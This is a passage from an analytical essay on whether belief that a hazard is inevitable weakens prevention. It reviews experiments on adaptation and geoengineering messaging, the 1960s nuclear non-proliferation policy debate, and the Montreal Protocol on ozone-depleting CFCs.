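National evidence is better on whether individual measures are futile. *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation* (Eskander and Fankhauser, 2020) compared changes in emissions in 133 countries from 1999 to 2016 with the number of climate laws each had passed, allowing for differences in income and other factors. Each new law lowered carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 0.78 per cent over its first three years and by 1.79 per cent in the longer term. Together, the laws prevented about 38 billion tonnes of emissions, roughly a year of the global total. These estimates also come from observation, so they may partly reflect that countries already turning to cleaner energy found it easier to pass laws. Still, they are consistent with the idea that measures that look negligible individually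 add up.

A convincing test of crowding out would need some towns to receive adaptation money for reasons unrelated to their politics. For example, a national government might award flood-defence grants by lottery among equally exposed towns. Researchers could then compare how spending on cutting emissions and the strictness of local emissions rules changed in towns that won and towns that lost.

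## Do people want less prevention when told that a hazard is unavoidable or manageable?

Randomized experiments are much easier to run on individuals than on towns. Researchers randomly choose who hears about adaptation, then compare how much each group wants to prevent the hazard. This cannot show what a ministry would do, but it can test whether hearing about adaptation makes people want less prevention, which was the fear behind the old taboo on discussing it.

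These experiments use two messages that are easy to confuse. One is that a remedy exists, and the other is that prevention has failed or will fail. Telling a smoker that doctors have become better at treating lung cancer makes the harm seem more manageable, while saying that quitting is pointless after forty years of smoking makes it seem unavoidable. Most of the experiments test news of a remedy, which doesn't imply that the harm is inevitable.

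Hearing about a remedy could make people want either less prevention or more. Those who feel safer may take less care, as when a cyclist with a new helmet rides faster, which psychologists call risk compensation. But a remedy can also make people more aware of the danger. New residents who see a flood siren, for example, may realize that the river floods. They may then want more prevention, even though an effective remedy makes prevention somewhat less valuable.

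### Hearing about adaptation

Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, studied 513 Norwegian farmers, mostly growers of vegetables and potatoes. Some watched a 90-second video about how cover crops, planted alongside or after the main crop, could help their own farms cope with a changing climate. Others watched a video about how cover crops could reduce emissions, and a control group watched nothing. The researchers then asked whether the farmers supported a national agreement to cut emissions from agriculture.

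In the control group, 54 per cent were in favour, compared with 66 per cent of those who saw the emissions video and 75 per cent of those who saw the adaptation video. Learning about adaptation seems to have raised support for prevention. It also made the farmers more concerned about local effects of climate change, which would make sense if the video drew attention to the danger.

The difference between the two videos could have been due to chance, so any reminder of climate change might have had a similar effect. The gain also disappeared when the researchers left out farmers who had strongly supported the agreement beforehand. The videos did not change what farmers did. Between 15 and 17 per cent of each group applied for a subsidy for cover crops that autumn, although about half had said they intended to.

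Earlier experiments gave less consistent results. Byfuglien and colleagues describe one from 2014 in which Evans and colleagues asked some participants about sea-level rise and how their community could adapt to it. Those participants then said they were more willing to reduce their own emissions than people who had not answered the questions. Urban and colleagues later ran five experiments in four countries and found that thinking about adaptation improved attitudes to emission cuts in two of the five.

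Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, gave people a news article about an irrigation technology. Different versions presented the technology as a way to improve efficiency, reduce emissions or protect farms from drought. Political moderates who read the drought version rated climate change as a higher priority than other moderates did, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. The evidence for a rise is weak, because the effect appeared in only one political group and a second experiment did not reproduce it. Neither experiment found the fall that critics of adaptation had feared.

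In Britain in 2014, researchers assigned 800 people to read about either cutting emissions or adapting to climate change. On average, support for emission policies did not differ between the two groups. Among people who had cared little about climate change beforehand, those who read about adaptation were more supportive than those who read about emissions. Everyone read one of the two texts, so this difference could mean that the adaptation text raised support or that the emissions text lowered it.

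Support for adaptation can also rise without support for prevention falling. *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2025) surveyed 1,516 Republicans. Some were told that adaptation was a response to extreme weather, and others that it was a response to extreme weather caused by human-driven climate change. Leaving out climate change raised support for adaptation policies from 4.23 to 4.59 on a seven-point scale, while support for emission policies barely differed (4.18 and 4.17). However, everyone answered the adaptation questions first, so the experiment could not detect whether doing so lowered support for emission policies equally in both groups.

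Telling people that adaptation is expensive can increase their support for prevention. Political scientists writing in The Conversation describe an experiment in which 2,000 Americans read about a proposal for a higher petrol tax. Some also read what it would cost to live with unchecked warming, such as an extra $500 a year on household electricity bills. Mentioning these costs modestly increased support for the tax. That is reasonable, since prevention is more worthwhile when adaptation is expensive, but the experiment doesn't show how people react when adaptation looks cheap and effective.

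### Hearing about geoengineering

Geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate on a large scale, is a harder test because it can look like a replacement for cutting emissions. Solar geoengineering would reflect some sunlight away from the Earth, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might lower temperatures fairly cheaply but would leave the carbon dioxide in the air. Many experts fear that even discussing it will weaken support for emission cuts, which they usually call moral hazard.

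*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) tested this on 2,284 Americans. Each participant read a short text about solar geoengineering, cutting emissions, or racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to hide the study's purpose. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could keep the money or give it to one of three charities.

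| Outcome | Read about solar geoengineering | Read about cutting emissions | Read about racism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to the climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo calculated that they could rule out a change of 5 percentage points or more in the share of participants who donated. That is a third of the roughly 15 per cent who gave, so the experiment rules out a collapse in donations but could have missed a modest fall.

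*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* reports a much larger experiment, which reached about 340,000 people on Facebook. Messages about solar geoengineering or removing carbon dioxide from the air mostly had the same effect as ordinary climate messages on people's willingness to support a large American environmental charity. The exceptions involved extreme messengers and framings. With so many people, the experiment should have detected even a small average effect, at least on how people respond to a message as they scroll past it.

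People who are told that a hazard is manageable sometimes want less prevention, but this is not the usual result. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo cite a 2019 American experiment in which Raimi and colleagues found that reading about geoengineering lowered support for emission cuts, by an amount that depended on how the text described the technology. They also cite two experiments, one of them German, in which support for prevention rose, and another that found no effect.

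These experiments all test people one at a time, but countries also have to consider what other countries will do. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, had 120 students play a game in groups of three. Each round, players received 100 units of play money, part of which they later exchanged for real money, and chose how much to invest in prevention that protected the whole group. After five rounds, some of the students gained a second option. Once the group had seen how much everyone had invested, any player could use solar geoengineering for free to reduce the remaining damage.

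In the first five rounds, the two groups of students invested almost the same amount, about 48 units each. In the later rounds, the average fell to 32.6 units without geoengineering and 41.0 units with it. Investment in games like this usually declines as players lose trust in each other, so the geoengineering option slowed the decline rather than making students more generous.

The rules of the game may explain this result. The highest level of geoengineering that any player chose applied to the whole group, and too much was as much a problem as too little. On average, groups ended up with 25 per cent more than was best for them. Cherry and colleagues suggest that players may have invested in prevention to give others less reason to overuse geoengineering. A similar fear might encourage governments to cut emissions if a rival were preparing to cool the planet. A sea wall would not raise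 that fear because it threatens nobody abroad, so the game is poor evidence about ordinary adaptation.

### A policymaker who expects others to relax

Governments also have to guess how the public will react to a remedy, and a wrong guess can reduce prevention. In *Climate Games* (2024), Andrews, Delton and Kline describe a game they first reported in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022). Four "citizens" each had 100 tokens, worth a cent apiece. A simulated climate disaster would destroy these unless the citizens together paid 160 tokens to prevent it.

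A fifth player, the "policymaker", had 60 tokens at stake but could not contribute any. The policymaker could instead use geoengineering, which was free. If it worked, it prevented the disaster however much the citizens contributed, and if it failed, it left them no worse off. A computer set its chance of success at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent and told only the policymaker. The citizens learned whether the policymaker had used geoengineering, but not whether it had worked, and then decided how much to contribute.

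The citizens paid the same amount either way, which was sensible. A citizen who paid a fair share of 40 would keep 60 if the others did the same. One who paid nothing and relied on geoengineering would keep 100 only if it worked, for an expected 50 at average odds. Andrews and colleagues chose the numbers so that paying less would be a mistake. The game therefore shows that people were not too optimistic about a remedy, but it doesn't show how they would behave if they had good reason to pay less.

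The policymakers acted as if they expected the citizens to pay less. Ninety-nine per cent of the policymakers used geoengineering when it had a 90 per cent chance of working, but only 39 per cent did when it had a 10 per cent chance.

To see why a policymaker might refuse a free remedy, suppose that the citizens have an 80 per cent chance of raising the 160 tokens if they hear that nobody is using geoengineering. The policymaker fears that this will fall to 50 per cent if they hear that it is in use. The chance of avoiding disaster is then as follows:

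| Chance that geoengineering works | Without it | With it, if the citizens relax | With it, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 55% | 82% |
| 50% | 80% | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 80% | 95% | 98% |

A policymaker who expects citizens to contribute less in response to geoengineering will use it only when it is very likely to work, because otherwise it cannot make up for the lost contributions. A policymaker who expects no reaction will always use it. Citizens did not in fact contribute less, so the policymakers who held back gave up extra protection without gaining anything. In this example, the loss is 2 percentage points when geoengineering has a 10 per cent chance of working and 10 points when it has a 50 per cent chance. Policymakers made this error most often when the chance was low, which is when it reduced protection least.

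Fear of crowding out therefore reduced the group's total effort to prevent the disaster, even though no crowding out occurred. A ministry could make the same mistake by refusing to fund or discuss a partial remedy in case the public loses interest in prevention. This is almost the opposite of fatalism, because the ministry would be trying to protect prevention.

A simpler explanation may also be that some policymakers thought a 10 per cent chance was not worth taking, even at no cost. That would be a futility argument, and the players' choices alone cannot distinguish it from a fear that citizens would relax.

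In a second experiment, Andrews and colleagues did not tell half of the citizens the possible odds, which left more room for wishful thinking. They also added groups whose instructions did not mention geoengineering. Citizens paid about 50 tokens in every condition, and very slightly less when the instructions mentioned geoengineering.

### Hearing that it is too late

There is less research on fatalism itself. Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, analysed two surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who believed climate change was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay to address the problem. The belief seemed to discourage even those who saw climate change as dangerous.

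This is a correlation, so it does not show that fatalism made people unwilling to pay. People who dislike paying may find it convenient to believe that paying would be useless, or distrust of government may cause both attitudes.

Experiments can separate these possibilities, but the messages they use are often gloomy without presenting the hazard as unavoidable. In one, researchers asked a nationally representative sample of 1,760 Americans about the climate measures in the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law with $369 billion for clean energy and related programmes. Some first read that climate change "may soon outpace our ability to adapt" and that a mass extinction was under way. Reading this lowered support for the law among independents, who identify with neither main party.

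An effect in one political group is modest evidence. Readers also never saw a claim in the passage that cutting emissions would fail, and they then read a description of the law that said it could help reduce American emissions by 40 per cent from 2005 levels. The experiment is therefore a better test of dread than of a belief that prevention is useless.

Researchers who compared several ways of encouraging climate action report in Scientific American that "doom and gloom" messages had no effect on support for climate policies but reduced the effort people put into planting trees. It is therefore risky to rely on opinion polls alone, because a discouraged person may still approve of a policy while doing less to help.

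Frightening information may also make prevention look more expensive than it is. Andrews and colleagues describe another game, in which groups of four students knew how much a disaster would cost them but not how much preventing it would cost. A computer chose the two amounts independently, and the researchers told the players this. Players who faced a costlier disaster still guessed that preventing it would cost more.

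Players in the game who faced a costlier disaster contributed more, and often more than was best for their own earnings, so thinking that a problem is expensive to solve is evidently different from thinking that nobody can solve it. In real life, though, believing that a problem is expensive to solve could still lead people to give up on prevention as unaffordable.

If people withdraw support because they think prevention is useless, showing them that it works should restore some of it. The economist Stantcheva and her co-authors surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries and found that support for a climate policy depended partly on whether people thought it would reduce emissions. In an experiment within the survey, videos explaining how policies work raised support for them, while videos showing only the effects of climate change did not.

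This is the best experimental evidence, though indirect, that beliefs about whether a hazard responds to policy affect support for prevention. Support also depended on how much people thought a policy would cost them and poor households, and an explanation of the policy may have eased those worries too. A direct test would randomly assign some people to read that prevention cannot succeed. Researchers planned a related experiment for spring 2026, in which some participants would read that human psychology makes inaction on climate change inevitable.

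### From citizens to governments

The experiments are fairly good evidence that a brief message about a remedy does not turn the public against prevention. Governments, though, keep the same assumptions for years. British officials worked for almost a decade under a strategy that treated a pandemic as unstoppable, and constant repetition of that idea may have an effect that a single 90-second video does not.

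Increases in support may not last either. Fang and Innocenti (2024), in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, showed 2,688 Americans videos that explained a carbon tax, corrected mistaken beliefs about how others view climate action, or did both. Support for the tax rose, but the increase faded after several months. The Norwegian farmers answered immediately after watching their video, so their enthusiasm for the emissions agreement could also have faded.

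Another difficulty is that most participants could support as much prevention and adaptation as they liked, whereas a finance ministry has to divide a limited budget between them. In *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation* (2024), Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel gave 2,182 Germans 10 euros each to divide between cutting emissions and adaptation in Germany. Participants first read about either near-term climate risks to Germany or long-term risks to the whole world. Perceiving more near-term danger to Germany led people to give more to adaptation, while perceiving more long-term global danger led them to give more to emission cuts.

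The German result qualifies the hopeful one from Norway, where farmers who were more concerned about local harm also showed more support for emission cuts. Those farmers could favour the emissions agreement without giving up any adaptation, but when the budget is fixed, the same concern can shift money from prevention to adaptation. The German result is therefore a better guide to how a government might divide its spending after a flood or heatwave. It is less relevant to emission limits and other rules, which do not compete with sea walls for money.

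The people in these experiments were also not officials. The "policymakers" in the geoengineering game were members of the public recruited online, with 60 cents at stake. A real minister has advisers and more information, but must also deal with lobbyists, elections and other departments. These pressures could make crowding out weaker or stronger, and the games don't show which.

Public opinion is only one way that believing a risk is inevitable can reduce prevention. The experiments help us understand voters, who can refuse to pay for a carbon tax. But Britain lacked mass testing in 2020 partly because of what its planners believed, and nobody had asked voters whether they wanted it. To learn how such beliefs affect officials, researchers would need to vary what planners read and then see which options they put to ministers.

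## When have governments kept up prevention although failure was widely expected?

Officials sometimes keep looking for ways to prevent a hazard even when they expect to fail. In the early 1960s, many American officials expected nuclear weapons to spread to a dozen or more countries. Some concluded that the United States should accept part of this spread, but after a long internal argument the government tried harder to stop it.

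### A forecast with a condition

In March 1963 a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a nuclear test ban treaty after years of failed talks. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) admitted that his hopes had dimmed, but said he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He imagined a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25 nuclear powers.

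Kennedy was forecasting what would happen without prevention, as the words "unless we are successful" show, and he used the forecast as a reason to keep negotiating. Less than five months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban all nuclear tests except those underground.

American intelligence agencies were calmer. *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (Miller 2015), a draft paper based largely on declassified documents, describes a June 1963 estimate that eight countries had the technical means to build a bomb but only China seemed to be trying. The agencies expected India, Japan and Germany to refrain from building one even after a Chinese test.

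Kennedy accepted some kinds of nuclear spread. He offered missiles to Britain and France for their nuclear forces and supported the Multilateral Force (MLF), a plan for NATO allies to share control of a nuclear fleet.

### The case for accepting some spread

China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. American officials had provisionally ruled out a pre-emptive strike the month before, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. The test worried them partly because China was poor, which suggested that many other countries could build a bomb too.

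Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had asked that June whether the government had seriously considered giving India nuclear weapons if China acquired them. In November he could still imagine situations in which an Indian or Japanese bomb would be desirable. His deputy George Ball suggested a pool of weapons on which India or Japan could draw. These ideas appealed because a friendly nuclear power in Asia might balance China.

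President Lyndon Johnson asked Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, to lead a committee of former officials and other experts on the spread of nuclear weapons. At its first meeting, Gilpatric noted that some people in government thought the spread might be "inevitable and in some cases even desirable". If it was inevitable, opposing it would be futile, but anyone who thought an Indian bomb desirable would have no reason to oppose it even if opposition would work.

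According to Miller, who draws on the historian Francis Gavin, the committee considered four policies:

1. Permit the spread, at least to selected countries, because it was unstoppable or sometimes useful.
2. Continue to oppose it where this was fairly cheap.
3. Accept substantial costs and risks to prevent it.
4. Make prevention the highest priority of American foreign policy, and try to reverse existing nuclear programmes.

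Gilpatric's main argument against the first policy was that one exception would lead to others. He thought an Indian bomb could lead to a Pakistani one, then an Egyptian and an Israeli one, while a Japanese bomb could encourage Germany and Italy to build their own. Suppose an Indian bomb would do 10 units of harm and raise the chance of a bomb in each of four other countries by 50 percentage points. If each of those bombs would also do 10 units of harm, the expected harm from the Indian bomb is 30 units, and an official who considered India alone would undervalue preventing it.

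A State Department paper that December argued that the spread of nuclear weapons "may not now be inevitable but soon will be" if the United States failed to act promptly. It added that even a small chance of halting the spread might be worth a dozen MLFs. The basic decision model supports that judgment if the loss is great enough.

Another way to resist fatalism was to ask what each government wanted from a bomb. Rostow (1964), in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, a memorandum by the State Department's head of policy planning, listed motives such as national pride, a seat at the highest diplomatic talks and protection if allies failed to help. He weighed these against the expense, the danger of becoming a target and the risk of losing a superpower's support. The balance differed between countries. Israel's motive was almost purely military, for example, whereas pride mattered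 in India and the cost probably weighed heavily there. Rostow wanted policies that would change these calculations, country by country. In effect he was asking how much policy could reduce the risk, which could not be learned from a forecast of 15 or 20 nuclear powers.

### From the Gilpatric report to the treaty

Gilpatric's group, officially the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, reported on 21 January 1965. Its members had started with different opinions but unanimously chose a policy close to the third option. They believed the world was "fast approaching a point of no return" and conceded that even a major effort might not halt or greatly slow the spread of nuclear weapons. They recommended the effort anyway, because "even partial success would be worth the costs".

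The committee proposed a worldwide treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, a ban on all nuclear tests, and nuclear-free zones in Latin America and Africa. It suggested that if India promised not to build a bomb, the United States could assure it of help against a nuclear attack, support its scientific programmes and back it for a larger role in the United Nations. If Israel developed a bomb, it would lose American assurances against being overrun by Egypt. The committee also proposed that officials prepare economic penalties strong enough to reverse a country's decision to acquire nuclear weapons.

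The committee doubted that other countries would forgo nuclear weapons indefinitely while the superpowers continued their arms race. It therefore also proposed freezing the number of American and Soviet missiles and bombers, with cuts of perhaps 30 per cent.

Johnson did not adopt the report at once. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that Rusk had "real doubts" about it, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The White House kept the report secret, and Johnson never formally issued the order the committee had drafted to carry it out. But in June 1965 he told the government's disarmament agency to draw up a programme to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

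The Multilateral Force (MLF) was the largest obstacle to a treaty. The Soviet Union refused to sign as long as the MLF might give West Germany a share in controlling nuclear weapons, but Rusk and Ball feared that without it West Germany would seek its own bomb. By 1966 the United States had let the plan fade, and West Germany had accepted a larger role in nuclear planning instead. Growing fear of an Indian bomb then led Johnson to press for an agreement, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

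Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers commit to working towards disarmament. More than 190 countries have joined. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and only North Korea has acquired them in the past 25 years, according to the Belfer Center's *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* (2025), a report by a task force of former American officials and scholars.

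The Gilpatric Committee worried about seven countries that did not yet have a nuclear bomb: India, Japan, Pakistan, Israel, Egypt, West Germany and Sweden. Only India, Pakistan and Israel went on to build one.

### Why pessimism led to more effort

One reason is that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes expensive plants that are hard to hide, so other governments have something to watch and restrict. The committee expected nuclear power to eventually put these materials within reach of every industrial country. In the State Department's *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a draft from August 1964, the disarmament agency also predicted that the spread of large power reactors would increase the number of countries able to build a bomb. Inspections and export controls were still worthwhile because they delayed the spread of nuclear weapons.

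Taiwan and South Korea show how governments could use that time. Both wanted nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. The United States threatened to end nuclear assistance, arms sales and its security relationship with both, and both gave in. Such threats work only if a weapons programme takes long enough for someone to discover it.

The superpowers also shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, since the Soviet Union feared a nuclear-armed West Germany as much as the United States feared an Indian bomb. In October 1965 Rusk suggested to his Soviet counterpart that they coordinate their policies to keep both Egypt and Israel from getting the bomb. Each superpower could press its own friends, which weakened the objection that neither could stop the spread alone.

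American promises of protection reduced other countries' demand for nuclear weapons. A protected country had less reason to pay for its own deterrent and risked losing American protection if it built one. India never received a guarantee that satisfied it, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. This fits this explanation, although Indian leaders also cared about prestige and independence.

Adaptation looked worse than prevention. The committee thought defences against small nuclear forces might help substantially, but concluded that millions of American lives would always be at risk. The United States could also try to stay out of other countries' nuclear wars, but William Foster, head of the disarmament agency, argued in Time's 1965 essay *Nuclear Proliferation* that this would require it to give up its commitments all over the world.

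But the scale of the threat cannot fully explain the effort. British influenza planners also expected a catastrophe, but they concentrated on coping with it because they thought nothing could stop the virus. Rostow and Gilpatric, by contrast, could name the governments whose decisions would determine the outcome.

### Did the treaty prevent the spread?

The gap between the 25 nuclear powers Kennedy warned of and today's nine is weak evidence that prevention worked, because 25 may never have been likely. In 1962 the Central Intelligence Agency had already told the disarmament agency that government reports exaggerated how soon and how far nuclear weapons would spread. Most countries have never wanted a bomb. The committee thought Japan might be close to a decision on acquiring nuclear weapons, but 60 per cent of the Japanese public opposed acquiring them and 14 per cent were in favour in a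 December 1967 poll reported in Hughes's *Intelligence Note From the Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*.

The treaty's effect is also hard to separate from the effects of the pressure and promises around it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but later withdrew. Taiwan and South Korea gave way to American threats, which might have worked without a treaty. Scholars also disagree about why the superpowers wanted one. Miller emphasises their fear that China's nuclear test would lead one country after another to seek the bomb. He also describes two rival accounts, one that they wanted to keep control of their allies and another that they wanted to stop West Germany and India in particular.

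Some critics argue that the bargain did more harm than good because sharing peaceful nuclear technology led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built. Trager (2022) reports this argument in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*. He himself credits security guarantees with easing the fears of countries that gave up the option of nuclear weapons.

Gavin's work supports parts of both views. In *Blasts from the Past*, he credits the committee with helping to transform American policy and prepare the way for the treaty. But he is also sceptical of nuclear alarm. In *How Dangerous?*, Gavin (2020) points out that eight more states have built the bomb since 1945 and many others could, yet nobody has used one in war since then. This record counts against the prediction that every new nuclear power brings disaster, but it is weaker evidence that a world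 with three times as many nuclear powers would be safe.

The best evidence that prevention worked comes from individual countries. According to the Belfer Center, more states have started nuclear weapons programmes and given them up than have nuclear weapons now. Some would have stopped anyway, because a bomb is expensive and makes its owner a target. But outside pressure is a plausible cause where a government stopped after a specific threat, as in Taiwan and South Korea.

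Enforcing nonproliferation has been expensive and risky for the United States. It keeps forces abroad partly to reassure allies, and each security guarantee could draw it into a war. Punishing an ally that builds a bomb may also damage the alliance. The United States tried to stop Pakistan's nuclear programme while keeping good relations with its government, and failed.

Using force against a nuclear programme can make the problem worse. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. The Belfer Center's task force thinks the attacks set the programme back but may also have strengthened the Iranian government's belief that it needs a bomb. Iran expelled international inspectors afterwards. Exaggerating the threat also does harm. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it wrongly believed that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Gavin argues that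 China's bomb had been a far more terrifying threat than Iraq, which makes American restraint towards China in 1964 a useful comparison.

### Hats, sunglasses and the ozone layer

In 1987, when governments were negotiating over chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a senior American official raised the possibility of adapting to ozone loss instead of preventing it. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

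The prospects for a strong treaty on CFCs were uncertain. The 1985 Vienna Convention required no cuts, European producers resisted deep cuts, and scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole.

On 29 May 1987 the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal reported that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, favoured "personal protection" over a treaty, meaning that people would wear hats, sunglasses and sun cream to avoid skin cancer and eye damage. Hodel said the reports misrepresented him and he had only wanted President Reagan to see a range of options before committing to cuts.

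Comparing adaptation with prevention is sensible, and the Gilpatric Committee had done the same. But American negotiators already had authority to seek large reductions, so reopening the question during the talks could have weakened their position, whatever Hodel intended.

Environmental campaigners ridiculed the proposal by wearing hats and sunglasses for the press and pointing out that crops, cattle and fish could not do the same. In early June the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging Reagan to seek a strong agreement, and later that month he approved a position that included deep cuts. The mockery probably helped the treaty's supporters, although they had already been building support in Congress for months.

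On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it in 1990, agreeing to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

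### What the treaty cost and what it saved

A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the argument over CFCs inside the Reagan administration. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later described it as a turning point. The council found that, despite the scientific uncertainty, the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controlling CFCs.

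The Environmental Protection Agency published its full estimates in 1988, after the signing, so they cannot explain why Reagan supported the treaty. They do show how strong the case was:

| Policy | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The same cuts by the US alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion |

Most of the benefits were deaths avoided many decades later, so the totals depend heavily on how much an analyst values future lives. But the benefits exceeded the costs by enough to allow for large errors. If hats and sun cream had prevented nine-tenths of the harm, the protocol would still have saved the United States about 17 times what it cost.

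For the United States, the benefits of acting alone would also have been about 65 times the costs, so it had reason to cut CFCs even if it expected the talks to fail. Few countries have a similar reason to cut carbon dioxide on their own.

The costs were low because substitutes either existed or could be developed. After the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, manufacturers switched to other propellants. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators was harder. DuPont, the largest producer, had worked on alternatives in the 1970s but dropped the research around 1980, when further regulation began to look unlikely. In 1986 it said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

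Before the protocol, companies expected no treaty, so none would invest in a costlier chemical that nobody had to buy. This helped to keep prevention expensive. Once the protocol led producers to expect CFC sales to fall, they had a reason to develop replacements, which made it easier for governments to agree to a complete phase-out. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

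### What the two cases share

In both cases, governments could watch and restrict a small number of suppliers without having to control every possible user. Only a few countries could export the most sensitive nuclear technology in the 1960s, and a few dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs.

Powerful countries also had their own reasons to act, and they offered incentives to countries that might otherwise have stayed out. Countries that renounced nuclear weapons were promised civilian nuclear technology, and some also had an ally's protection. The ozone treaty gave developing countries extra time and, from the early 1990s, money to switch to other chemicals. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined.

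Partial success was also valuable in both cases. One fewer nuclear power lowers the risk of war even if others remain, and each tonne of CFCs kept out of the air leaves more ozone intact. Australia's campaign against varroa was different, since a few surviving mites could restart the infestation.

The cases differ most in what countries had to give up. Countries that gave up the old refrigerants could switch to new ones that cool food about as well, but a government that fears invasion has no equally good substitute for nuclear weapons. An ally's security guarantee comes closest, but it can lose its value after the ally's next election. American allies have begun to doubt such guarantees, and the Belfer Center reports that alternatives, including national nuclear weapons, are being discussed in Warsaw, Berlin and Seoul.

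A company that secretly makes CFCs earns some money, whereas a government that secretly builds a nuclear bomb may gain lasting protection from attack, and its rivals may then want bombs too. Scientists can also detect CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

Preventing ozone loss became easier as factories switched to substitutes and the old chemicals lost their market, but preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has no end point, because the knowledge remains and the technology becomes easier to obtain. *Strategies of Inhibition* (Gavin, 2015) describes controlling nuclear proliferation as central to American strategy for several decades, alongside containing the Soviet Union. Containment ended when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but American governments still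 have to persuade each new generation of foreign leaders not to build a bomb.

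## Does the belief cause the drop in effort, or excuse it?

Governments that expect a hazard can differ in how much they do to prevent it, as the contrast between American nuclear officials and British pandemic planners suggests. Where pessimism and low effort occur together, the pessimism may have caused the low effort. Alternatively, a government that does not want to pay for prevention may find it convenient to believe that prevention is useless. Or prevention may really be useless, in which case officials are right to say so and to stop trying.

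### Three explanations and how to test them

Suppose a primary school stops checking its pupils for head lice, and the head teacher says that lice are inevitable. She may have given up after hearing that checks never work (discouragement). She may find the checks tedious and want a respectable reason to drop them (excuse). Or the local lice may resist every treatment, so finding them achieves nothing (infeasibility).

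Suppose the chemist starts selling a comb that works. If the head teacher was discouraged, she will resume the checks once someone convinces her that it works. If she wanted an excuse, she will find another one, such as the comb's price. If the checks had been infeasible, she will resume them quickly, because nothing else was stopping her.

| Explanation | What comes first | Who calls the hazard inevitable | What happens when new means appear |
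|---|---|---|---|
| Discouragement | The belief, before a serious effort has failed | Even people who would gain from prevention | Prevention resumes once people trust the new means |
| Excuse | The wish to avoid or end prevention | Mostly people who would pay for it or already opposed it | Opponents find another objection |
| Infeasibility | Evidence that prevention does not work | People with opposing interests who know the evidence | Prevention resumes soon |

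Discouragement and infeasibility are the hardest to tell apart, because in both cases people sincerely say that nothing works. The best test is to compare two governments that have the same means but different beliefs. If discouragement is the cause, the more hopeful government will do more and get better results, whereas if prevention is infeasible, its extra effort will achieve nothing.

A claim of inevitability that starts as an excuse can also cause a later drop in effort. A minister may call a hazard inevitable to excuse inaction, and a successor who reads the minister's strategy may sincerely believe it. If nobody then builds the means to prevent the hazard, the claim becomes true, at least for the first months of the next emergency.

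### Why governments favour adaptation whatever the facts

A government can neglect prevention without anyone deciding that a hazard is inevitable. Elections are one possible reason. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 across about 3,100 American counties. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood-control works and training for firefighters.

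Much of this preparedness is adaptation done in advance, so the study compares acting before a disaster with acting after it, rather than prevention with adaptation. But prevention has the same political weakness, because voters see nothing happen when it works.

Healy and Malhotra estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with relief and preparedness spending in the three years before each election. They controlled for disaster damage, the party's previous vote, lasting differences between counties and national swings. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain.

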